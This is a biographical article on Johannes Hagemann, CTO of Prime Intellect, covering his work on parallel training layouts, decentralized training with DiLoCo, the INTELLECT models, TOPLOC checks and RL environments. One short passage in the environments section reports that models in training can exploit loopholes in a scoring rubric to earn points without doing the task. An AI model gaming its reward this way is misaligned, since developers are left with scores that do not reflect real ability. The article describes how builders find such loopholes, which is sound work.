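# Johannes Hagemann, machine learning researcher and co-founder of Prime Intellect

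## Education and research before Prime Intellect

Johannes Hagemann is a German machine learning researcher and the chief technology officer of Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company that sells tools that other companies use to train their own AI models. He founded it with Vincent Weisser, and Axios (2026) reported that investors valued it at $1 billion in July 2026. His main research before Prime Intellect addressed the engineering problem of keeping hundreds of processors busy while they train a single language model.

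### Potsdam and Aleph Alpha

Hagemann was a student at the Hasso Plattner Institute (HPI), a computer science institute at the University of Potsdam, by July 2022. That month, *Less Is More* (Burmeister, Fernandez Rosas et al., 2022) listed him as the third of eight authors, with a student email address. The paper is about active learning, in which a partly trained model helps choose the images that a human expert should label next. Tracing an organ through a 3D scan slice by slice is slow and expensive, so a good rule for choosing slices could save a lot of work.

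Burmeister and colleagues compared six such rules with random choice on scans of the heart, the hippocampus and the prostate. Some rules picked the slices on which the model was least certain, others chose a varied or representative selection, and one took slices at regular intervals. Each run started with 32 labelled slices and added 16 in each of 50 rounds, for 832 in all. No rule beat random choice by a large margin, and the ranking changed from organ to organ. This may be partly because neighbouring slices look nearly alike, so a rule that favours uncertain slices can select near-duplicates.

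In November 2023, Hagemann was lead author of *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to divide up the training of large models. The paper lists his affiliations as HPI and Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models. The final version includes his Prime Intellect email address, which confirms that this author is the company's co-founder.

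Neither his company nor its investors name a degree, a graduation date or a thesis. When Prime Intellect introduced itself in April 2024, it cited his research experience in large-scale training at Aleph Alpha but gave no job title or dates (Prime Intellect, 2024). Radical Ventures, an investor, credits him with building training frameworks there. The double affiliation would fit a master's thesis written at a company under a university supervisor, but no published document confirms that. It is also unclear when he left Aleph Alpha, because Menlo Ventures, another investor, dates the founding of Prime Intellect to 2023, the year of the study. The dblp bibliography page *Johannes Hagemann* lists the two papers beside older ones on X-ray imaging and computational physics, which appear to be the work of a physicist with the same name.

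### Splitting one model across many GPUs

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, or weights, until it predicts text well. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. A program called the optimizer uses these values, the gradients, to update the weights. The arithmetic runs on GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation for training and running AI models.

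A large model does not fit on one GPU. At two bytes each, 65 billion parameters take up 130 gigabytes and their gradients another 130, while each A100 GPU in the 2023 study has 80 gigabytes of memory. The optimizer's data takes up additional memory. Engineers therefore have to split the work across several GPUs, which they can do in three basic ways.

Data parallelism gives every GPU a complete copy of the model and a different share of the text. The GPUs combine their gradients before each update, which keeps the copies identical. Data parallelism alone works only if the model fits on one GPU.

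Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across several GPUs. In every layer of the model, each GPU does part of the same multiplication, and the GPUs then combine their results.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. One GPU holds the first few layers and passes its output to the GPU with the next few, as on an assembly line. Some GPUs sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties, and engineers call this lost time the pipeline bubble. They shrink it by splitting the batch into smaller micro-batches, which keeps all the stages busy for most of the step. With *p* stages and *m* micro-batches, the usual estimate of the bubble is (*p* − 1)/*m* of the useful working time.

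Large training runs combine all three methods. Hagemann and colleagues give the example of 128 GPUs with a tensor split of 4 and a pipeline split of 2. Each copy of the model then occupies 8 GPUs, with four sharing the matrices of each of the two pipeline stages, so the 128 GPUs hold 16 copies working in data parallel. If the batch holds 2,048 text sequences, as it did in many of the study's runs, each copy handles 128 of them per step. With micro-batches of one sequence, each copy works through 128 micro-batches before the 16 copies pool their gradients.

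Memory complicates the choice further. To compute gradients, the software needs the intermediate results of every layer, called activations, which take a lot of memory to store. Activation checkpointing saves memory by discarding most of the activations and recalculating them when needed, so the software does some of the arithmetic twice.

To compare layouts, the study used model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the processors' theoretical computing speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Repeated arithmetic from checkpointing does not count. If *P* is the peak speed of the hardware in operations per second, then the highest possible throughput in tokens (pieces of text) per second is

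*R* = *P* / (6*N* + 12*LHQT*)

and MFU is the measured throughput divided by *R*. The expression in brackets is the number of operations per token. It allows six for each of the *N* parameters, two on the way forward through the model and four on the way back, and adds a term for the attention mechanism, which depends on the number of layers *L*, the attention heads per layer *H*, the size of each head *Q* and the sequence length *T*. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second. Meta's Llama model with 65 billion parameters needs about 406 billion per token, so one A100 could process at most 768 tokens a second. Meta reported around 380, for an MFU of a little over 49%.

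### The 2023 study

Hagemann and his co-authors used up to 256 A100s, eight per machine, and Aleph Alpha's in-house training software. They took Llama-type models of 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters and varied the tensor split, the pipeline split, the micro-batch size and the use of checkpointing. They also tested with and without a faster routine for normalization, a small operation that keeps the numbers passing between layers in a stable range. They ran each of the roughly 360 combinations for ten training steps, discarded the first step as a warm-up and averaged the other nine. They did not train any model to completion, so the results measure training speed but not model quality.

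The clearest finding, contrary to earlier advice, was that micro-batches of a single sequence gave the highest MFU for every type of model tested. Narayanan and colleagues, whose 2021 work on the training software Megatron-LM was the main point of reference, had found that larger micro-batches raised throughput, but they had held the tensor and pipeline splits fixed while varying the micro-batch size. Hagemann and colleagues varied all the settings together. A smaller micro-batch needs less memory, which often makes it possible to split the model across fewer GPUs or to do without checkpointing. Either change can improve efficiency more than a larger micro-batch would.

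Smaller micro-batches also shorten the bubble. The best layout for the 65-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs had a tensor split of 2 and a pipeline split of 8, which leaves eight copies of the model with 256 sequences each. By the estimate above, the bubble would be 7/256 of working time, or under 3%, with micro-batches of one sequence, and 7/64, or about 11%, with micro-batches of four.

That layout departed from the Megatron-LM work, which had recommended splitting evenly between tensor and pipeline parallelism, up to the number of GPUs in one machine. In the new measurements, 2 × 8 (tensor × pipeline) beat the even 4 × 4, and 8 × 2 did considerably worse. The smaller models also did better with pipeline than with tensor parallelism wherever the sweep allowed a comparison. The team attributed the difference to newer software, especially FlashAttention-2, which computes attention while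 moving less data in and out of the GPU's main memory and storing fewer intermediate results.

The fastest layouts did not use checkpointing, but for models above 13 billion parameters this was possible only because FlashAttention-2 freed so much memory. The faster normalization routine raised MFU by up to 14 percentage points. With it, each GPU could hold the whole 13-billion-parameter model without a tensor or pipeline split, provided the GPUs divided the optimizer state among themselves.

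That model achieved the headline MFU of 70.5%. The best published results for comparison came from the company MosaicML, which had released efficiency figures for its MPT models.

| Model size (parameters) | Tokens per sequence | Hagemann and colleagues, 64 GPUs | MosaicML | MosaicML's GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 2,048 | 70.5% | 52.5% | 64 |
| 13 billion | 8,192 | 62.7% | 52.8% | 8 |
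| 30 billion | 2,048 | 61.9% | 52.9% | 64 |
| 30 billion | 8,192 | 60.2% | 42.6% | 8 |
| 65 billion (MosaicML: 70 billion) | 2,048 | 59.6% | 53.3% | 64 |

The comparison is loose, as the paper notes. The models differ in design, and the Aleph Alpha models used an unusually large vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which can inflate the MFU. Meta's 49% also came from a run on 2,048 GPUs, which are harder to keep busy than 64. An 18-point lead would probably remain after accounting for these differences, but the six-point lead in the last row is less certain.

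The 70.5% was a record in late 2023, set on a type of GPU that already had a successor. The paper recommends that readers with other hardware run a small benchmark, and predicts that newer chips with faster low-precision arithmetic will change some of its recommendations. Others have since searched more widely. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, for example, is based on more than 4,100 experiments with up to 512 GPUs. The study's method of searching the settings jointly, because the best value of one depends on the others, will probably stay useful longer than its specific results.

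The team presented an early version of the paper on 16 December 2023 at the Workshop on Advancing Neural Network Training, part of the NeurIPS machine learning conference in New Orleans. The workshop's *Schedule* (2023) lists a five-minute slot for it. The final version appeared in 2024 at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM). By then, Hagemann was running Prime Intellect with Weisser.

### The dependence on fast links

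Every layout in the study relies on data moving between GPUs almost without delay. The links inside each machine carried 600 gigabytes per second. InfiniBand, a type of data-centre network, linked the machines with connections of 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second. Ordinary internet lines are far slower, and signals take much longer to arrive over them.

Hagemann later discussed the consequences in *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Tensor parallelism is the most demanding because the GPUs have to exchange results in every layer. If the GPUs sharing a matrix were on different continents, with a delay of 100 milliseconds per exchange, a single micro-batch would spend at least eight seconds waiting during its forward pass through the 80 layers of the 65-billion-parameter model, regardless of bandwidth. Pipeline parallelism needs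 exchanges only between consecutive stages, or seven for eight stages, but it still needs them for every micro-batch.

Data parallelism tolerates slow connections best of the three, because the copies exchange gradients only once per step. The gradients of a 13-billion-parameter model still come to 26 gigabytes at two bytes each. At the record efficiency, 64 A100s complete a step of that model in about 25 seconds, and transferring the gradients over a 25-gigabyte-per-second connection takes about one more second. Over an internet line of one gigabit per second, the same transfer takes about three and a half minutes. The GPUs would be idle for most of that time, and an MFU of 70% would drop below 10%.

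On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Hagemann gave a rule of thumb that ordinary data parallelism becomes impractical for large models on links slower than about 100 gigabits per second. Slower links can still work if the copies of the model pool their results less often than every step. In DiLoCo, a Google DeepMind method that Prime Intellect later built on, the copies train separately for hundreds of steps at a time.

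## Founding Prime Intellect and training models across continents

Vincent Weisser, Hagemann's co-founder, came from cryptocurrency and science funding. He studied at CODE University of Applied Sciences and co-founded dex.blue, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to AI Engineer's *Vincent Weisser*, a conference profile. He then moved into "decentralized science", a movement that uses blockchain tools to pay for research outside the usual grant system. He led AI work at Molecule, which turns research patents and data into tradable tokens, and helped to start VitaDAO, a collective that funds research on ageing. (A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group whose members typically hold tokens and vote on how to spend a common fund.)

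Neither founder seems to have published an account of how they met. Deep Tech Week's profile *Vincent Weisser* and Menlo Ventures both date the company to 2023, but Prime Intellect did not introduce itself publicly until 22 April 2024. In its launch post, the company presented Hagemann as the expert on training large models and Weisser as the builder of research communities. It also announced $5.5 million in seed funding, much of it from cryptocurrency investors. Distributed Global and CoinFund led the round, and the individual backers included Clem Delangue of Hugging Face and Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

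Both founders signed the post, which set out a four-step plan:

1. Gather GPUs from many providers into one marketplace.
2. Build software that can train a single model on scattered and dissimilar hardware.
3. Train open models with outside contributors, in areas such as language, code and science.
4. Launch a protocol that gives contributors shared ownership of the models, and work together towards artificial general intelligence that benefits everyone.

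Only the marketplace was running at the time, in beta. *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform* (Rowe, 2024) reported Weisser's argument for the rest of the plan, which was that university researchers lacked computing power, large companies worked behind closed doors, and there was "no middle ground". Weisser also pointed out that Google had needed more than one cluster to train its Gemini model. The second step of the plan most needed Hagemann's expertise.

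Sami Jaghouar, now head of research, did much of that work with him. Exa's *Prime Intellect Executives*, a company directory, lists Jaghouar as a former senior machine-learning engineer at Jina AI and Hagemann as a former AI research engineer at Aleph Alpha. A second directory, PL Network's *Prime Intellect AI*, lists Jaghouar and the engineer Kemal Erdem as founders and misspells both names. The founder label is almost certainly a mistake, since only Weisser and Hagemann signed the launch post, Intel Capital's *Prime Intellect* lists the same two as co-founders, and Jaghouar calls himself "founding engineer" on his website.

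Jaghouar is the first author and Hagemann the last on all three of the company's main reports on decentralized training. In machine learning, the first author usually does the largest share of the work and the last usually supervises it. The order suggests that Jaghouar led the projects day to day while Hagemann directed the research.

### How DiLoCo works

The first two of these projects, OpenDiLoCo and INTELLECT-1, use DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind. As in ordinary data parallelism, each participating site, or worker, has its own copy of the model and its own text. One round goes as follows:

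1. All workers start from the same weights, *θ*.
2. Each worker trains alone for *H* steps, often several hundred, and ends with its own weights, *θᵢ*.
3. Each worker subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference, *Δᵢ* = *θ* − *θᵢ*, is its pseudo-gradient.
4. The workers average their pseudo-gradients over the internet.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer uses the average to update *θ*, and the next round starts from the result.

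If one weight starts at 1.00 and two workers move it to 0.90 and 0.80, their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15. Subtracting this from 1.00 gives 0.85, the average of the two new values. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, which adds part of the movement from earlier rounds. Douillard and colleagues found that this produced much better models than plain averaging.

Hagemann told The Cognitive Revolution in February 2025 that the case for DiLoCo was "very empirical". Researchers had long known that copies of a model could train separately for a while, and DeepMind showed that this worked well for language models. He added that DiLoCo is less efficient early in training but catches up later. At first, all the workers push the weights in the same direction, so merging their results adds little. Merging helps more later, when each worker learns something different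 from its own text.

### OpenDiLoCo

DeepMind had tried the method on models of up to 400 million parameters. In July 2024, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann published *OpenDiLoCo*, which provided open-source code for the method and repeated the main experiment with a model of 150 million parameters. Eight workers trained for 88,000 steps and exchanged results every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 13.73 (perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism, with the same amount of computation and 500 times as many exchanges, reached 13.68. A single copy trained on an eighth of the data reached 16.17.

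The match came only at the very end of the run. After 44,000 steps, eight workers did clearly worse than ordinary data parallelism, and the team recommended four for a run of that length.

Results were more mixed for a model of 1.1 billion parameters trained with four workers. Data parallelism reached 10.52, while DiLoCo reached 10.76 with exchanges every 125 steps and 11.14 with exchanges every 500. The team suspected that the longer interval left too few exchanges, since this run was shorter and used larger batches.

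They then trained the larger model on four machines in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware. Each machine had eight H100s, the successor to the A100, and the connections between the machines carried 127 to 935 megabits per second. The machines trained independently for about 67 minutes at a time and then exchanged results for five, so communication took up 6.9% of the time. But this test used the 500-step interval, which had lowered quality more. At 125 steps, exchanges of the same length would have taken up about 23% of the time.

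### INTELLECT-1

The next model was about nine times larger. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of a 10-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens between 10 October and 22 November 2024. Thirty companies and individuals contributed computing power. At its peak, the training ran on 14 machines with eight H100s each, spread across North America, Europe and Asia.

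INTELLECT-1 sent 10 gigabytes of data every 100 steps, where ordinary data parallelism at 32 bits per number would have sent 40 gigabytes per step, or 4,000 in total. Its workers exchanged results only once every 100 steps, which cut the traffic by a factor of 100, and rounded each number to 8 bits before sending it, which cut the traffic by another factor of four. Together these changes reduced traffic 400-fold, or 200-fold compared with the many data-centre runs that already send gradients at 16 bits.

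A round of 100 steps took 38 minutes. With machines on three continents, the exchange that followed took a median of 469 seconds, so the GPUs spent 83% of their time computing. With machines only in the United States, the exchange took a median of 103 seconds and the GPUs spent 96% of their time computing. Without the 400-fold reduction in communication, the same global connections would have needed about half an hour to exchange gradients after every 23 seconds of computation.

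Unreliable machines were another problem. The software dropped any machine that sent no signal for six seconds, and the others kept training. When a new machine joined, the rest paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it copied the model. Once, four of the twelve machines went offline at the same time, and the team had to restart from a saved checkpoint.

The finished model was weak for its date. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, it scored 37.5%. Meta's first Llama models, released in early 2023 and trained on a similar amount of text, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. Post-training with the company Arcee AI raised INTELLECT-1's score to 49.9%, but this stage used outputs from Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model that Meta had trained centrally.

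It is hard to tell how much DiLoCo itself reduced the model's quality, because measuring that would take a second, centralized run on the same data, which Hagemann said was too expensive for a small startup. He also said that each machine had to hold the whole model, and 10 billion parameters was about the most that fitted. A model of 100 billion would still have needed too much network traffic. The method had worked well with up to about 16 workers, but with many more, the useful signal in their pseudo-gradients began to disappear. Hagemann wanted to use hundreds or thousands.

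### Reinforcement learning and INTELLECT-2

The company's next project avoided some of these limits by using reinforcement learning (RL) instead of pre-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a fixed collection. In RL, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to QwQ-32B, Alibaba's open model with 32 billion parameters. They used 285,000 mathematics and programming problems with answers that software could check. In each round, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, with a small deduction for missing a requested length.

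The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group of 16. If four are correct, it makes those four more likely and the other twelve less likely. If all 16 get the same score, there is no difference to learn from, so the system requests more answers until it has a full batch of useful ones.

RL suits scattered machines because most of the computation goes into generating answers, which in INTELLECT-2 took about 4.5 times as much as updating the weights. A machine that generates answers needs a recent copy of the model but does not have to exchange anything with the other machines doing the same job. It sends back mostly text, which is far smaller than a set of gradients. In pre-training, by contrast, every machine changes its own copy of the weights, and the copies drift apart unless the machines keep merging them.

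The heaviest traffic in INTELLECT-2 was the delivery of new weights, 62 gigabytes that took an average of 14 minutes to reach all the contributors. The contributors could keep writing answers with an older version without waiting. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers from weights up to four steps out of date did no visible harm. The main runs used a delay of two steps, and a full round took the training machines a little over 20 minutes.

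Only answer generation was decentralized. One trusted cluster made all the weight updates, and central servers assigned the work. Anyone with suitable hardware, including some consumer GPUs, could apply to contribute.

| Benchmark | INTELLECT-2 | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 78.8 | 76.6 | 78.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 66.1 | 64.1 |
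| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.8 | 66.3 | 71.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.5 | 83.4 | 82.7 |

Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2 in May 2025. The model was close to the best open reasoning models at the time, but nearly all of its ability came from QwQ-32B. Its largest gain over QwQ-32B was 2.2 points on AIME 2024, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem test. The team attributed the small gains to Alibaba having already trained QwQ-32B extensively with RL, leaving little room for improvement. INTELLECT-2 also failed to learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, and the team could not determine why. The project was more successful as a test of the infrastructure, because the training cluster rarely had to wait for the contributors.

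### Checking the work of strangers

Open participation lets contributors cheat, for example by running a smaller model to save money and passing off its answers as those of the model they were supposed to run. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a check for this. Jack Min Ong was the first author and Hagemann was again the last.

For every token, a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers in its last layer and uses them to choose the next token. A different model or prompt produces different numbers, so they can serve as a fingerprint. For a model with 8 billion parameters, storing them all would take 262 kilobytes per 32 tokens. TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens. It treats the position and value of each as a point on a graph, finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, and saves the coefficients. The proof takes up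 258 bytes.

A validator then runs the finished answer through the genuine model. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of producing them one by one. The validator finds the 128 largest numbers from its own run and compares them with the polynomial's values at the same positions.

The two sets rarely match exactly, because different GPUs round differently. An ordinary cryptographic hash would change completely with the smallest discrepancy. TOPLOC relies on large numbers because they are the least sensitive to rounding. It accepts a proof if at most 38 of the 128 numbers differ in exponent (roughly, their order of magnitude) and the remaining digits are close on average.

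Rerunning the same model and prompt on different GPUs and software produced at most 28 such mismatches. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but they covered only four models and three altered prompts. Ong and colleagues warn that slight changes to a model or prompt are much harder to detect.

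A contributor can also get around the check by writing the answer with a smaller model and then running it once through the genuine model to get a valid proof. For INTELLECT-2, the company therefore also looked at the probability the genuine model assigned to each token, because text from a smaller model contains too many tokens with a probability near zero. The system also chose each contributor's problems, so nobody could pick the easy ones, and it penalized and expelled anyone whose work failed a check.

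### Decentralized training in 2026

Other groups have since taken decentralized pre-training further. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. INTELLECT-1 had accepted only approved contributors, but Covenant-72B was open to anyone with a server of at least eight B200s, a newer and more powerful GPU. Its workers exchanged compressed pseudo-gradients every 30 steps. To detect cheating, a validator measured whether a contributor's update improved the model's predictions.

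Lidin and colleagues tested several models under the same conditions, without giving them worked examples. This is why INTELLECT-1 scores lower in their tests than in its own report.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Trained | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | over the internet | 32.7 |
| Psyche Consilience (unfinished) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | over the internet | 24.2 |
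| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | over the internet | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | centrally | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | centrally | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2, which was nearly three years old by then. The main reason for the lag is probably the scale of training. Estimated at six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024, took about 80 times as many as Covenant-72B.

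Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used an approach that Hagemann had doubted, splitting an 8.6-billion-parameter model into pipeline stages so that each contributor held only part of it. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most with consumer GPUs, and the run was 63% as efficient as a centralized one. Hagemann had told The Cognitive Revolution that he was "a bit bearish" on pipelines over the internet, because the data passed between stages grows with the length of the text. Avraham and colleagues compressed this data about a hundredfold, but they trained on ordinary web text, whereas Hagemann's main concern was the very long texts involved in training reasoning models.

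Google DeepMind has continued to develop DiLoCo. In the original method, one slow or broken site holds up all the others at the next exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version without this wait, in which a central program merges whatever updates have arrived and the other sites keep training. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, conventional training spent 40% of the available time on useful work. Splitting the chips into 16 independent groups raised this to 86%. No volunteer network is anywhere near that size, so the companies that already own the most chips may benefit most from the method.

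## His role as the company turned to tools for other developers

Prime Intellect has moved away from training on scattered computers. INTELLECT-2 relied on outside contributors in May 2025, but the company trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster later that year. It then turned much of the software from that project into products. By November 2026 it offered model training, computing power and a service for running finished models, according to the jobs site Wellfound.

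Hagemann remains chief technology officer and Weisser chief executive, according to Radical Ventures' portfolio page. Exa's directory describes Hagemann's job as leading the technology for the company's training infrastructure and open research. He is also the contact for questions about INTELLECT-3.

### INTELLECT-3

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 106 billion parameters, about ten times as many as INTELLECT-1. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many small sub-networks, so about 12 billion parameters are active for any one token. The team started from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and did only the post-training.

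Hagemann is listed last of the 22 authors, as he was on the earlier reports. Jaghouar is third, Will Brown fourth and Jannik Straube eighth. The list does not show what each author did, so Straube's part in the project is unclear.

The cluster had 512 H200 GPUs in 64 machines, joined by InfiniBand at 400 gigabits per second, more than 400 times the speed of the best connection in OpenDiLoCo's four-site test. These links were fast enough to train without DiLoCo, and TOPLOC's checks were unnecessary because the cluster included no strangers' machines. The whole project, including trial runs, took two months.

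One idea did carry over from INTELLECT-2: using separate GPUs to generate answers and to update the model's weights. During reinforcement learning, 44 machines generated answers and 16 updated the model. Senghaas and colleagues note that answer generation could also run across several clusters, so the software still allows a distributed run.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. The larger of its two phases used about 217 billion tokens of examples, with reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1 model. Reinforcement learning followed, with the same number of problems and attempts per step as in INTELLECT-2.

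Attempts vary greatly in length, and waiting for the longest would leave many GPUs idle. The system started new attempts as soon as others finished and loaded new weights into the machines writing answers, even partway through an answer. Several versions of the model could contribute to one answer, and the system discarded any answer that involved more than eight. A step took about 25 minutes, but more than twice as long without the mid-answer updates.

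As in INTELLECT-2, the algorithm compared each attempt with the rest of its group, here by subtracting the group's average score. A second calculation dealt with a mismatch between the two halves of the system, which could give the same token quite different probabilities even when they held identical weights. For each token, the team computed

*k* = *p*(training software) / *p*(answer-writing software)

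and multiplied the token's contribution by *k* if it lay between 0.5 and 5. Outside that range, they ignored the token. A token with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25 counts with a weight of 1.2, for example, while one with 0.02 and 0.20 does not count at all. The team found this filter critical, because the mismatch could otherwise crash a run several days in.

| Benchmark | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | GLM-4.6 | DeepSeek v3.2 |
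|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 92.0 | 88.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 90.3 | 84.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 69.3 | 61.5 | 73.0 | 71.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.4 | 73.3 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 81.9 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 84.6 |

INTELLECT-3 is best compared with GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's post-trained version of the same base model. INTELLECT-3 beat it on every test, by up to eight points, whereas INTELLECT-2 had barely improved on its starting model. Some of that lead may come from DeepSeek's worked examples, so it does not show the effect of reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek v3.2, which is more than six times as large, scored higher than INTELLECT-3 on everything in the table except competition mathematics. INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when the training run ended.

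### What an environment is

INTELLECT-3 was trained in reinforcement learning environments, which became the centre of the company's business. Brown, the research lead, had already written *verifiers*, an open-source library for building them. He came from Morgan Stanley's machine learning research group, according to Radical Ventures. Brown and Hagemann explained the idea in early 2026 on Sequoia Capital's podcast, in the episode *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*.

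An environment consists of a set of tasks, a harness (the tools and rules through which the model acts) and a rubric that scores the result. Brown usually demonstrates this with the word game Wordle. The tasks are hidden five-letter words. The harness takes each guess and marks which letters are in the right place and which belong elsewhere in the word. The rubric might give a point for finding the word. Over many games, training strengthens whatever led to high scores, such as using earlier clues. Brown said that even a tiny model visibly improves within an hour on a couple of GPUs.

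More practical environments have the same structure. In one that the INTELLECT-3 team built, the model gets a real software project with a reported bug. It can run commands and edit files for up to 200 turns, and then the project's own tests show whether the fix worked.

Developers can also use an environment only to measure a model, not to train it, which is how Brown described an evaluation. Keeping the two uses separate matters because a model that has practised on the test tasks may score well on them without being any better at new ones.

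A model in training may also exploit loopholes in the rubric to collect points without doing the task. Brown said that environment makers use small training runs to find these loopholes. Cost limits how realistic an environment can be. Copying a company's full database for a customer-service task would be wasteful, so designers can build a small one with only the records the task might require.

### The Environments Hub and Lab

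The Environments Hub is a public library of these packages. Hagemann told Sequoia Capital that the idea came from seeing many separate open-source implementations, and that the company wanted to standardize them. The company also wanted to offer features that an ordinary code-sharing site could not, such as testing an environment on all the leading models at once. Senghaas and colleagues counted more than 500 environments on the Hub by the end of 2025.

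People publish, copy and adapt each other's work there. One of the most widely adapted environments is WikiSearch, in which a model answers questions by searching Wikipedia pages. A company can replace those pages with its own documents and train a search agent for internal use. Brown said many users keep such versions private but compare them with the public ones.

Lab is the paid service for training in these environments. A customer picks an open model and an environment and sets a few options in a short text file. Prime Intellect supplies the GPUs, generates the model's attempts at the problems and updates the model. The company's example file is for training a model with 0.8 billion parameters for 100 steps, with eight attempts at each problem. Prime Intellect said at launch that Lab supported only LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added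 ones.

The company also sells access to Prime Sandboxes, a system first built for INTELLECT-3. Models in training write code that may be faulty or harmful, so it has to run in isolated containers called sandboxes. The INTELLECT-3 team needed more than 4,000 at once for programming problems alone. At that scale, the team measured delays of up to 2.5 seconds per command with standard tools, so it built a faster system.

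### Why Hagemann thinks companies should train their own models

Hagemann's main argument on the Sequoia podcast concerned what he called the "product model optimization loop". OpenAI can tune its models to work well in ChatGPT, and Anthropic can do the same for its programming tool Claude Code. Most other companies have to build on a general model and adjust it through prompts. He added that as a lab's own product becomes popular, the lab has less reason to improve its models for rival startups.

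His favourite example was Cursor, a programming tool whose makers trained their own model, Composer 1. They used Cursor itself as the training environment, so the model practised with the same tools it would have in the finished product. Hagemann expected many more startups to do this, both to improve existing products and to build ones that would be impossible without it.

He gave no figures for Cursor's gain, but the company has since published some for its own customers. The finance company Ramp used Lab to train a 35-billion-parameter model to find answers in spreadsheets. According to Prime Intellect's *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* (2026), the model beat Anthropic's Opus at this task and ran 27% faster than Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, at a much lower cost. In a project with the chipmaker NVIDIA, about 11 hours of training on 128 GPUs raised a model's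 score on a test of business workflows from 34.0% to 57.7%, according to Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence*.

These results support Hagemann's claim for narrow, repetitive tasks that a program can score, but they do not show that most companies would benefit. A new general model can also outperform a tuned one, though a company that keeps its environment can repeat the training on a newer base model.

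That depends on someone releasing a newer base model. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the training software needs access to a model's weights, which rules out closed models unless their owners cooperate. Prime Intellect has helped others, including Arcee AI, its partner on INTELLECT-1, to pre-train open models. But INTELLECT-3 started from a Z.ai model, and Lab's customers also rely on companies that can afford pre-training and are willing to release the models they produce.

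Hagemann also said that a large company may have nobody who can debug a GPU cluster. Lab takes over that work, which is similar to what he did at Aleph Alpha. Customers still need to define the task and decide what counts as success.

### Recursive language models

In the Sequoia interview, Hagemann described his own research interest in context, the text that a model can take in at once. Context length has a hard limit, so developers usually write fixed rules for what the model should keep, shorten or drop. He said he had long wanted models to learn to manage their own context, and he considered recursive language models (RLMs), an idea from the researcher Alex Zhang, one of the most promising approaches.

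An RLM keeps a long text outside the model's context, as a variable in a running Python session. The model writes code to search the text, extract the relevant parts and send them to other language models, which return their answers to the session. Given 500 contracts, for example, it could have a separate model check each one and then read only the 500 short replies.

Hagemann said that simply giving existing models this setup had already improved their results on very long tasks. By July 2026, the company was training models to use it. In August, *Prime Agent*, by Karten, Zhang and Thomas, introduced an open-source coding agent based on the idea. Using Anthropic's Opus 5, the agent scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, above the reported score for human experts.

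In October the company used the agent to rewrite its own code in Rust. Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026) report in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* that more than 2,000 agents worked on this for two weeks and used over 200 billion tokens. The agents ran on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 through Prime Intellect's own service, so the company was again combining its own tools with another developer's model.

### The 2026 funding round

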